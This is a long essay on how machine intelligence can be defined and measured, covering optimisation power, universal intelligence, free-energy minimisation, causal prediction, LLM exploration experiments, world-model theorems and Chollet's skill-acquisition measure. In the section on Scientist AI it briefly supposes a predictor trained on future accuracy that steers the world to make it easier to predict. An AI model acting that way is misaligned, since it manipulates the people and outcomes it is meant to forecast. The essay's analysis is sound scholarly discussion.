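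Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person immediately sees a short program that solves it. The task would be harder than the second for a system that could only submit strings and be told whether they were right. He distinguishes a problem's difficulty, the optimisation power a solution exerts, and the intelligence used to find that solution. This explains why the scores differ from our impressions, but Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way to quantify the power of a mind. Dividing by computing time makes the problem worse, because the program that alternates 0 and 1 scores its ten million bits with hardly any computation.

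Requiring breadth deals with this better, since the alternating program can do nothing else. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence in full as "efficient cross-domain optimization". But he doesn't say how to weight the domains, so the definition can't rank a system superb in two domains against one fairly good in ten.

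### Rewards supplied and preferences inferred

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call Legg and Hutter's definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition and optimization power both measure how well a system reaches good outcomes in many settings, but they can rank the same system very differently because they differ in who decides which outcomes are good.

Universal intelligence rewards wins in chess, so a program that skilfully tries to lose would score lower in that environment than one that moved at random. Its optimisation power would be high, because it almost always gets the outcome it prefers. A tester can measure universal intelligence without guessing a system's preferences, but the measure may underrate a system that never worked out what the reward was for. Optimisation power avoids that risk, but the tester has to infer the preferences.

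Modest preferences also limit the score. Another comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. Half of the possible outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around the Sun to power a search for any remaining trace.

### How the number changes

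A thermostat's measured optimisation power depends heavily on the baseline and on the preferences the tester attributes to it. Suppose it is set to 20°C and the room ends up at 21°C. The figures for the unheated room are invented.

| Baseline | Preference attributed | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every temperature from −10°C to 40°C equally likely | As close to 20°C as possible | 4% | 4.6 |
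| The room without heating on a mild day | As close to 20°C as possible | 50% | 1.0 |
| The room without heating on a winter night | As close to 20°C as possible | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Every temperature from −10°C to 40°C equally likely | As hot as possible | 38% | 1.4 |
| Every temperature from −10°C to 40°C equally likely | Above freezing | 80% | 0.3 |

The first baseline is a random draw from all outcomes, as in Yudkowsky's posts. The next two follow a summary in a 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power*, where the measure is how improbable the goal would be without the process. This version gives the thermostat less credit on days when the room would have been warm anyway, which seems right, but someone has to work out what would have happened without it.

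Complex objects allow even more choice of baseline. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, so measured against all of them, the Corolla represents an enormous number of bits. If the baseline is a few thousand ways to assemble the parts of its air conditioner, a mechanic who finds the one that works scores about 12 bits. People tend to use their own abilities as the baseline. They give little credit for a solution they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people say AI has made no progress.

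Later writers have looked for a better measure. Matt MacDermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reviews several and asks whether optimisation could have one consistent scale, as information has had since the mathematician Claude Shannon defined it in bits. He considers an agent that chooses from a set of actions to bring about an outcome. A tester could then define the baseline over actions, and compare the thermostat with a switch that turns the heating on and off at random. This comparison is easier to try out than an average over all possible temperatures, but someone still has to choose which actions to include and how likely each one is.

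### When a system has a goal

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic problem. Without some limit on the preferences we consider, we can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. An observer could claim that the thermostat's goal was 21°C to the nearest hundredth of a degree and credit it with 12.3 bits. If 30 coin tosses land in some irregular order, the observer could also claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that order and credit it with 30 bits.

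*Measuring Optimization Power* answers with the same idea that links prediction to compression. Attributing a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of what happens. Stating that the hidden mind wanted those 30 results takes about 30 bits, as many as listing the results, so it doesn't shorten the description. A goal that the observer infers from some of the evidence must help predict the rest. It must also predict better than any simpler explanation, which "it wants to land heads" fails to do for a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well.

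Describing a system by its goals is most useful when an observer can predict the result but not the steps. Yudkowsky adds that the system should reach the same goal from different starting points and under different conditions. If the slightest change would have led to a different result, describing the chain of causes works just as well.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton reached a similar view from a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* quotes it as "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." Using this definition requires knowing what counts as a goal. In a 2016 essay, Sutton borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that having a goal depends on the relation between a system and an observer. For Sutton, a system is goal-seeking if an observer can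 understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

Sutton's example is also a thermostat. A resident does best to think of it as trying to keep the house at 20°C. Without knowing anything about the wiring, the resident can then predict that the heating will come on if someone opens a window in January, and that the room will return to 20°C once the window is closed. A technician repairing the thermostat does better to think about its mechanism. If a switch has stuck, the mechanism explains why the house keeps getting hotter, while anyone relying on the supposed goal would wrongly expect 20°C.

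So the thermostat has a goal for the resident but not for the technician. It isn't very intelligent in either case, since it scores only a few bits and can only control the heating. But goals that depend on the observer are an unreliable basis for measurement. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person like the moving parts of a machine. By Sutton's criterion, people would then have no goals from that mind's point of view, and it would have no preferences by which to score them, even though their abilities hadn't changed. A tester who sets the goal avoids this problem, but then has to check that the system is pursuing it.

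### Intelligence, competence and power

McCarthy's definition includes only the computational part of achieving goals. A bigger boiler would help the thermostat keep the house warm in a cold winter, but the computation would not change. The definition gives no way to separate the computational part from the rest, or to decide which computations count. *On the definition of intelligence* (2020) quotes McCarthy's 2007 admission that nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent.

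Hanson made the same complaint about optimisation power, because wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Suppose someone slow-witted learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. That person can now achieve things that Einstein can't, without being more intelligent than him. Conversely, a brilliant AI with no connection to the outside world would achieve nothing and score zero. Chen's example of the person with a superhuman robot and Gamez's example of the heavy rock raised the same problem for other measures based on success.

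Yudkowsky agrees that optimisation power is not intelligence. He says someone who loses their limbs becomes less powerful, but must be very intelligent if they can still get the world to do what they want. Raw power is the better measure for some purposes. An AI that can wipe out humanity is just as dangerous even if it wastes most of its computing time, so someone assessing that danger should count everything the AI can use.

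A tester can compare intelligence by holding fixed the other things that affect results. One commenter imagined two identical computers buried on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy to get out. They differ greatly in optimisation power, but any test that gave them the same energy would rank them equally. IQ tests apply this principle by giving everyone the same time and forbidding calculators. A tester can likewise give two AI systems the same tools, budget and starting position, so that money and connections can't explain a difference in their results.

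The level at which the tester fixes these resources still matters, as MC-AIXI's weaker results in short trials showed. Knowledge is also much harder to equalise than money, which the tester can cut off by closing a bank account. The tester can't easily make a system forget a password, and would instead have to count what it already knows against it.

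## Whether good prediction is enough for good action

Chen argues against defining intelligence as accurate prediction with the example of two people who look at the same clouds and predict rain. Only one takes an umbrella and stays dry, but by this definition they are equally intelligent. Legg and Hutter had the same gap between predicting well and acting well in mind when they wrote that success takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

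A defender of the definition can reply that the second person may not mind getting wet. The case counts against the definition only if both wanted to stay dry. In another of Chen's examples, two people expect a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses at a reasonable price and makes a fortune renting them out when demand is high. Chen says they made the same prediction and the second was better at benefiting from it. But the second must also have foreseen that presses would run short, so she may have predicted more than the first person did.

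An agent can predict well and still act badly. A person can want to stay dry, know that an umbrella would help, and still leave without one. The agent on Legg and Hutter's playground slide could predict its next reward exactly and never climb. Prediction still matters, because an agent with no idea what its actions lead to would in effect act at random. The disagreement is about what else good action needs.

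### The dark room

One view is that good action requires only good prediction, because wanting something is a way of predicting it. In predictive processing, someone who expects to be dry but is getting wet can correct the prediction error by opening an umbrella. The neuroscientist Karl Friston extends this idea to all living things in his free-energy principle. He holds that organisms act to keep surprise low, where surprise is the log loss of their own predictions about what they sense. Free energy is an upper limit on this surprise.

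Many animals play and explore, even though staying in a dark, quiet room would seem to be the easiest way to avoid surprise. Friston, Thornton and Clark debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the animal's model as well as on what it senses. A dark room provides steady signals, but an animal that expects light and food would find the darkness surprising.

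Suppose an animal's model gives a 1% probability to a day in a dark room without food and divides the other 99% equally among eight kinds of ordinary day. The surprise is then about 3 bits for an ordinary day and 6.6 bits for a day in the dark room. An animal that minimises surprise will therefore leave the room, even though every day there is the same. Animals that evolved to live in caves have a different model and will stay.

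This works only if the animal never learns to expect the dark. After a month in the room, a good forecaster would give a high probability to another dark day, and its surprise would fall almost to zero. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* answers that some expectations are innate, such as those that make animals avoid dehydration and low blood sugar. But an expectation of food that stays the same however hungry the animal gets is a poor forecast and works much more like a desire. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* builds such desires into the model as "prior preferences" and finds that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent has them.

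Chris Thornton, the information theorist, makes a related objection with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All of them minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, the first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge, and the second does nothing. The third finds plain patches of colour improbable, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth works out that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. Almost any behaviour minimises surprise if an agent can have any model at all, while an agent with no model beyond the raw signals should go to the dark room.

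Friston responds that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise. The philosopher Andy Clark objects that one first has to specify the robots' job and the period over which to take the average. A tester therefore could not rank the four robots by surprise without deciding what they were supposed to do, which sets a goal. Friston's reply explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it does so by treating their goals as expectations.

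In *Controlled optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied to a newer version of the objection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, thinks it is probably a mistake to extend predictive processing beyond perception.

### Prediction for the sake of control

Other supporters of the prediction view have revised it to include the purpose of prediction. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (2025), Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens refine the definition two of them proposed in *Intelligence as Accurate Prediction* (2022). They now describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, which an organism achieves by reducing its uncertainty about a changing environment. A shorter version, *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), concedes that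 "prediction alone is not sufficient".

Regulating body temperature is a simple case of control. Nerve cells sense the temperature, the brain compares it with a set level, and the body shivers or widens its blood vessels to reduce the difference. More complex control requires looking ahead. An animal in a new place tries routes physically, but once it has a model of the place, it can simulate them instead and save energy.

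On this view, accuracy has two parts, which the shorter paper calls trueness and precision. "There is food somewhere in this forest" may be true, but it isn't precise enough to help a hungry bird. The prediction must also arrive in time to act on, and the animal must be able to apply it in new surroundings. For example, a crow that hides its food under leaves in a forest may have to use straw on a riverbank. It keeps the abstract idea of covering the food and fills in new details, which the paper calls re-concretisation.

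Poth and colleagues think that language models are weak at this step. The shorter paper attributes the weakness to their learning from fixed collections of data, without a body or any direct contact with their surroundings. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that separates the lack of a body from other causes. The explanation also applies less clearly to an AI system that acts, sees the results and tries again. One could test it by teaching a system a task in one setting and measuring how well it copes when the materials change, but this test would score successful actions and so would not measure prediction alone.

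### Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis

Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to come from the prediction, so winning a lottery doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

Chen divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction is working out, without being prompted, what would happen, as in planning a route to a museum. It uses background knowledge and reasoning, and the person revises the forecast as new information comes in. Reactive prediction is quickly recognizing a pattern, as when someone sees a truck coming and jumps aside. Chen would test spontaneous prediction with generous time limits after giving everyone the necessary knowledge, and reactive prediction with very little time and one attempt.

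He calls the ability to benefit "gainability", and it also has two components. The first is thinking of possible actions. A student who finds ten solutions to a mathematical problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who finds two. The second is judging how good each resulting situation would be. In the umbrella case, both people predict the rain, but one of them may never think of taking an umbrella, or may misjudge how unpleasant it is to be wet.

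This explains the difference between the two people better than prediction alone does, but it also has the problems of measures based on success. Someone who controls a superhuman robot will gain more from the same predictions, an example Chen used against scoring rewards. Thinking of actions and judging situations are both mental abilities, so a tester could score the choices a person makes and ignore how well the robot carries them out. But scoring choices requires some standard of benefit. Chen's example is an animal licking its wound, which looks intelligent to an observer who thinks licking helps wounds heal and unintelligent to one who thinks it causes infection. He accepts this subjectivity because the everyday concept of intelligence is already partly subjective.

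The hypothesis also has no formula for combining its parts. Chen would still call a poor predictor highly intelligent if it were very good at thinking of possible actions, but he doesn't say how many good ideas make up for how much inaccuracy.

### Observation and intervention

Chen also claims that people predict equally well whether or not they are involved, so someone should be able to predict their own chess game as well as one on television. This may be true of chess, where both players can see the whole board. Elsewhere, predicting what usually follows an action is different from predicting what would follow if one took it.

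In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients have a severe case of a disease and 100 have a mild one. A drug raises the recovery rate in severe cases from 30% to 50% but makes no difference in mild cases, where 90% recover with or without it. The doctors know this, so they give the drug to 90 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones. The records list who received the drug and who recovered, but not how ill each patient was.

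| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who got the drug | 45 of 90 recover | 9 of 10 recover | 54% |
| Patients who did not | 3 of 10 recover | 81 of 90 recover | 84% |
| If everyone got the drug | 50 of 100 recover | 90 of 100 recover | 70% |
| If nobody did | 30 of 100 recover | 90 of 100 recover | 60% |

A system that learns from these records will forecast a 54% chance of recovery for patients on the drug and 84% for the others. As long as the doctors keep choosing treatments as before, these forecasts are right, and no predictor with the same information can get a better log score. But if the system takes over and gives each patient whichever treatment has the better forecast, nobody will get the drug. Recovery will fall to 60%, whereas giving everyone the drug would have brought it to 70%.

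The system mistakenly uses the chance of recovery among people who were seen to take the drug, instead of the chance if people are given it regardless of how ill they are. Statisticians write the first as P(recovery | drug), which is 54% here, and the second as P(recovery | do(drug)), which is 70%. They differ because severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would produce the same percentages. The system needs data on how ill the patients were, or results from a trial that assigns the drug at random.

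### When a model treats its own choices as evidence

The same confusion can arise when a system learns by predicting what an expert does and then acts on its predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that watches the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box gets opened contains the prize.

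Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It predicts that the expert is equally likely to choose either box, so it picks one at random. If it then treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, although the true chance is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. The model avoids it by treating its own action as an intervention, which gives no evidence of where the prize was beforehand. It also avoids the mistake if it can see where the prize is, because its action then adds no information.

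Another of their examples has five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model has learned from an expert who picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries an arm and wins nothing. The best arm loses 25% of the time and the others 75%, so this loss should cut the odds that the chosen arm is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But the expert picks an arm six times as often when it is the best. If the model counts its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies the odds by six, so they end up doubling after a loss.

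Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds for each approach. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run and mostly repeated a bad one in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms at first and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why treating actions as evidence goes wrong.

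A language model generates text by predicting the next word and adding it to its input, so it can mistake its own output for evidence about the world. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food AI says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says that it's tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI goes back to cheeseburgers because it treats its earlier statement as evidence about the menu.

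Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to do little harm when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. When they reveal less, the model can learn to avoid it if an expert shows it the right action after each of its own choices. Recordings of experts are not enough in general, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes. A test in which the model only continues such recordings has the same limitation, so a perfect score would not rule out self-delusion.

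### Stating the right choice and making another

A system may also work out what to do and then do something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gemma 2, a family of Google language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used a text version of the slot-machine problem, in which the model reads that it is in a room with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons and has to earn as much as it can in 50 presses. It sees its earlier presses and their rewards, writes down brief reasoning and chooses a button. A good player has to try enough buttons to find the best one before settling on it.

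The models settled on a button too early. Across 64 versions of the game with ten buttons, the smallest model tried an average of 40% of the buttons and the two larger ones 65%. When they chose without writing any reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. All did better than random play but worse than UCB, a standard algorithm that favours buttons it has tried less often.

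The researchers found that the models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, the models still took the greedy action (the button with the best results among those they had already tried) 64% of the time. The greedy action is sometimes the right one, so 64% is not an error rate, but it suggests that judging these models by how well they explain the best strategy would overestimate how well they play.

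Schmied and colleagues also found that when they showed the smallest model histories in which one button had been pressed many times, it chose that button up to 96% of the time, whatever reward the button gave. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, although the researchers, not the model, had written the history. The largest model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time but was still greedy.

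Training the models on the rewards from their own choices made them explore more and narrowed the gap between reasoning and action, though their exploration was still not optimal. The gap is therefore at least partly a result of how they were trained. The experiments cover only small and medium-sized models from one family, so they can't establish how far larger or newer models have the same problem. They do show that a system can know the right action and still not take it, so a tester has to measure both knowledge and action.

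### What a competent agent must know

Even if good prediction isn't enough for good action, it might still be necessary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can act well without an internal model, because it can look at the world and react to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned to predict its environment.

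*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use the term for an estimate of the probability that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another. Such an estimate is an interventional prediction, the kind that the hospital system lacked.

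The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions to choose from, that the environment's probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other, so there are no permanent traps. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state or completing a series of steps in order. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot is told either to repair a machine or to find an engineer.

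Two numbers describe the agent's ability. The first, *n*, is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. The second, δ, is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 90% of the best agent's. The theorem says that anyone who knows how the agent acts for each goal can work out every probability *P* in the environment with an error of at most

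√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. As a simplified example, suppose a lever sometimes sticks, and an observer wants to find out how often the agent expects it to work. The observer tells the agent to aim for either "the lever works on at most three of ten pulls" or "it works on more than three", and to show its choice by its first move. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. The observer then repeats the question, replacing three with four, then five, and so on. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at around seven, it must be treating the lever as working about 70% of the time, even if nobody trained it to make forecasts.

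For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error can reach 25 percentage points when goals have 10 steps, but only 7.5 points with 101 steps and 2.4 with 1,001. Even an agent that achieves long goals only a tenth as often as the best agent must still know a lot, because with 1,001 steps its error is at most about 7 points.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps could be wrong by almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore do well on nearly all its tasks and still know almost nothing about an unlikely disaster.

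A short-sighted agent only has to achieve goals with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a useful estimate of each action's chance of success from such an agent's behaviour, even if it always chooses perfectly. The agent needs to know only which action is more likely to succeed, so it would behave the same way whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. The table-based learners that Legg and Hutter ranked are short-sighted in this sense because they consider only the next reward.

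Real agents rarely see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this case. Richens and colleagues also report that they recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the theorem's requirements, and that errors were smaller for agents that could handle longer goals.

The theorem implies that an agent that scores high for action across many long goals has a fairly accurate model of the environment, at least for common events. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate part that makes forecasts, or that the agent could answer questions about them, because the knowledge may exist only in the pattern of its choices. Predicting well doesn't imply acting well, as the hospital and slot-machine examples show.

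### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering, which is choosing actions that bring about preferred outcomes. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the two develop differently as systems improve. Predictors with the same information become more alike, because there is only one reality to check them against. For example, any system that gets good at predicting the view from a window will expect a blue, grey or black sky.

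Systems don't necessarily become more alike as they get better at steering. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite outcomes. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, getting a pineapple pizza is a success for Bob and a failure for Alice. An observer who doesn't know their tastes can't tell which of them ordered well.

The supplement supports this division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, unless an agent pursues its goals inefficiently, its choices can be described by a set of probabilities and a utility function, which gives the value of each outcome to the agent. Observers can check the probabilities against what happens, but there is no such check for the utility function. In Aesop's fable, a fox lets a failure at steering spoil his prediction when he can't reach some grapes and decides that they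 must be sour. If he later turns down the same grapes when he could easily get them, he will miss something he wanted.

The claim that predictors converge applies only to forecasts that someone checks. Two systems could match the hospital's records equally well and still give different predictions of what would happen if every patient got the drug. Scoring them on more records would never show which was right.

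With that limitation, the division between prediction and steering explains why a tester has to set a goal before scoring steering but not before scoring forecasts. The choice of goal may not matter much, because many steering skills don't depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

### Can a strong predictor have no goals?

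If prediction and steering are separate, it might be possible to build a system that only predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a system could be very powerful, because good predictions take work. Someone who wants to predict the physical world may have to develop a theory, design an experiment to test it, and realise halfway through building the equipment that it needs stronger magnets. They count all of this as steering, along with choosing what to think about and in what order.

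In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues took the opposite position and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to estimate the risk of an action another AI system was about to take.

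The hospital example lends some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. A system that only read the records could never discover what the drug does, so somebody would have to run a trial. But the predictor doesn't have to run it. A Scientist AI could estimate how much each possible trial would reveal and leave people to decide which to carry out. This would probably be slower than letting the system experiment for itself, but the delay may be unavoidable if the system is to be kept from acting.

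Choosing what to think about is a harder case, since no one can make each of those choices for the system. Any program that decides which calculation to do next, such as a chess program choosing which line of play to examine, steers in this sense, but that doesn't give it goals outside the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a further argument that a system that becomes very good at directing its own thinking will also start trying to direct events.

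The way a system is scored could cause this. If training rewarded it for the accuracy of its future forecasts, and its answers could influence what people did, it could score better by giving answers that made the world easier to predict, as in the dark room example. If it were scored only on data collected beforehand, its answers couldn't change the outcomes, so it wouldn't have this incentive. The claim that strong prediction involves some steering is convincing, but it doesn't follow that every strong predictor must pursue goals in the world, because that depends on what the system is trained on and what it is allowed to do.

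### Is predicting text a goal?

Rich Sutton applied a similar distinction to language models in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next word is not a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change the text that comes next. A goal, in his view, has to concern the outside world. He added that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. A model trained on text can predict how a person would describe a drug's effects, but it doesn't give anyone the drug and watch the result.

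This is a fair description of a model learning from a fixed body of text, which is a passive environment. It fits less well once the model is in use, when its words become part of its later input and may also lead a user to reply or a computer to run a command. *A case for LLMs as self-predictors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets a model's outputs and their consequences as actions that close a loop between the model's predictions and its environment. But a river and its banks also shape each other, so a loop alone doesn't show that the model has a goal.

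A stronger reply, from Patel, is that developers later train language models by rewarding them for solving mathematical problems, which gives the models a goal besides imitating text. Schmied and colleagues trained models in a similar way on their button games, and the models became better at earning rewards. Sutton objected that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the answers without learning how the physical world responds to its actions. His objection applies less to the button games, because a model can learn what reward a button gives only by pressing it.

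Sutton's own account of goals also helps his critics, since a system needs only to be easier to understand through its outcomes than through its mechanisms to count as having a goal. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, and it runs the tests, finds an error and tries again until they pass. An observer will predict its next steps far better by assuming that it is trying to fix the program than by studying its billions of parameters. By Sutton's standard, the model has a goal while it works, even though much of its ability came from predicting text.

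His criticism therefore applies more strongly to the training method than to everything developers can build with it. He also complained that language models don't keep learning from experience as people and animals do. This is a separate criticism, because a system can use what it already knows to pursue a goal and still be slow to learn anything new.

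## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

Another definition of intelligence centers on learning new things, which Sutton complains language models do slowly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure of efficiency accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

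### Buying skill

When a person plays chess well, we can reasonably infer that they are intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the person must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers supplied what it needed to play chess. Chollet thinks we credit such a program with intelligence because we confuse the process that produces a skill with the skill itself.

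He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat some of the world's best players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

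Skill alone therefore doesn't show how intelligent a system is, unless the tester knows the prior knowledge and experience behind that skill. This requirement also gives a new answer to Block's giant look-up table, because Chollet would ask where the entries came from and count them against the machine.

For many purposes, only skill matters. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays has little reason to care how much data the developer used, as long as its X-rays resemble those in the training data. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a system will perform on a task that nobody prepared it for.

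### The learner and its program

Chollet distinguishes the intelligent system from the skill program it produces for a task, attributing intelligence to the system and skill to the program. If someone learns to drive, the learner is the system and the finished driving routine is the program. During training, the task presents situations, the program responds, and the system uses the feedback to revise the program. During evaluation, the program faces new situations and the system can no longer revise it.

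The curriculum is the sequence of situations and feedback in training. The scope is the set of tasks over which the tester measures intelligence. A narrow scope might contain only board games, while a broad one might include most things people can learn.

The other parts of the definition use Kolmogorov complexity, K(*S*), and a conditional version, K(*S* | *X*), which is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when *X* is available. Here *S* is the shortest skill program that performs well enough in the evaluation. Chollet defines three quantities, each as a fraction of K(*S*).

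**Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already has before training:

P = [K(*S*) − K(*S* | system at the start)] / K(*S*).

The measure of a system's priors for a task is 0 if the system knows nothing relevant and 1 if the solution is built in. Irrelevant knowledge does not count, so a chess program with a French dictionary in its memory has no more priors for chess than one without.

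**Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives in training:

E = Σ [K(*S* | system now) − K(*S* | system now, new data)] / K(*S*),

where the sum runs over the steps of the curriculum. An example that contains only noise, or only what the system already knows, adds nothing. If the system overlooks something useful, the same information counts again when it next appears. Experience can therefore exceed 1 for a system that needs to see everything several times.

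**Generalisation difficulty** is how much of the solution is still missing from the simplest program that does perfectly in training, even with the help of the system's initial knowledge. If *R* is that simplest program, then

GD = K(*S* | *R*, system at the start) / K(*S*).

Suppose a puzzle requires moving a square to the right until it hits a wall, but the wall is three cells away in every training example. The simplest program that fits the examples is "move three cells". This program fails when the wall is five cells away, and the generalisation difficulty depends on how much one would have to add to the program to correct it. If the distances had varied in training, "move three cells" would not have fitted the examples, and the difficulty would have been lower.

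This formula includes the system's initial knowledge because a situation can be new to a system but not to its developers. If the developers expected the wall to move and wrote a rule for it, the system can handle the change without having generalised. Chollet wants to credit a system only for handling situations that are new to both the system and its developers.

Generalisation difficulty also complicates the link between intelligence and compression. When this difficulty is above zero, the shortest program that fits the training data doesn't perform well enough in the evaluation, so a learner that kept only that program and threw away the rest of its experience would fail.

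### The formula

Chollet combines these quantities into a score:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [*w* · θ · Σ *p*(*C*) · GD / (P + E)].

The skill threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at a task. The weight *w* expresses how much the tester values that task and makes thresholds on different tasks comparable. *C* is a curriculum and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that never reaches it scores zero for that task, however little experience it used. The average covers every task in the scope.

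The fraction is the core of the measure. A system scores well if it can go far beyond its training (a high GD) with little initial knowledge and little experience (a low P + E). Chollet describes this as the rate at which a system converts information about some situations into skill in others.

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information to learn new skills. He mentions that one could also measure how efficiently it uses computing power, time or energy, or how much risk it takes while learning, but he leaves these out of the main definition.

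### Five examples or ten thousand

In an invented example, three systems reach a skill of 0.9 at sorting parcels. The solution is 1,000 bits long, and the first two systems start with 600 of those bits. The first, a quick learner, gets the other 400 from five examples that supply 80 useful bits each. The second, a slow learner, needs 10,000 examples. These supply an average of only 0.2 useful bits each, but 2,000 in total, because the system keeps missing the same information. The third system has the whole solution built in.

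For simplicity, each system has only one possible curriculum, with probability 1, and the task has a weight of 1.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Score | 0.27 | 0.017 | 0 |

The quick learner's score is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.27, about 16 times the slow learner's. Most of the difference comes from the generalisation difficulty. A program that fits 10,000 examples has to be close to the right rule, so little generalisation is left to do, whereas very different rules can fit five examples. If the difficulty had been 0.3 for both, the quick learner would have scored only 2.6 times as much, despite using five examples instead of 10,000, because the formula counts useful information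 rather than examples.

Priors and experience add up to 1 for both the first and third systems, because a learner that retains everything useful and ends up with exactly this solution must have got all of it from one source or the other. The pre-programmed system scores zero because its built-in solution leaves nothing to generalise.

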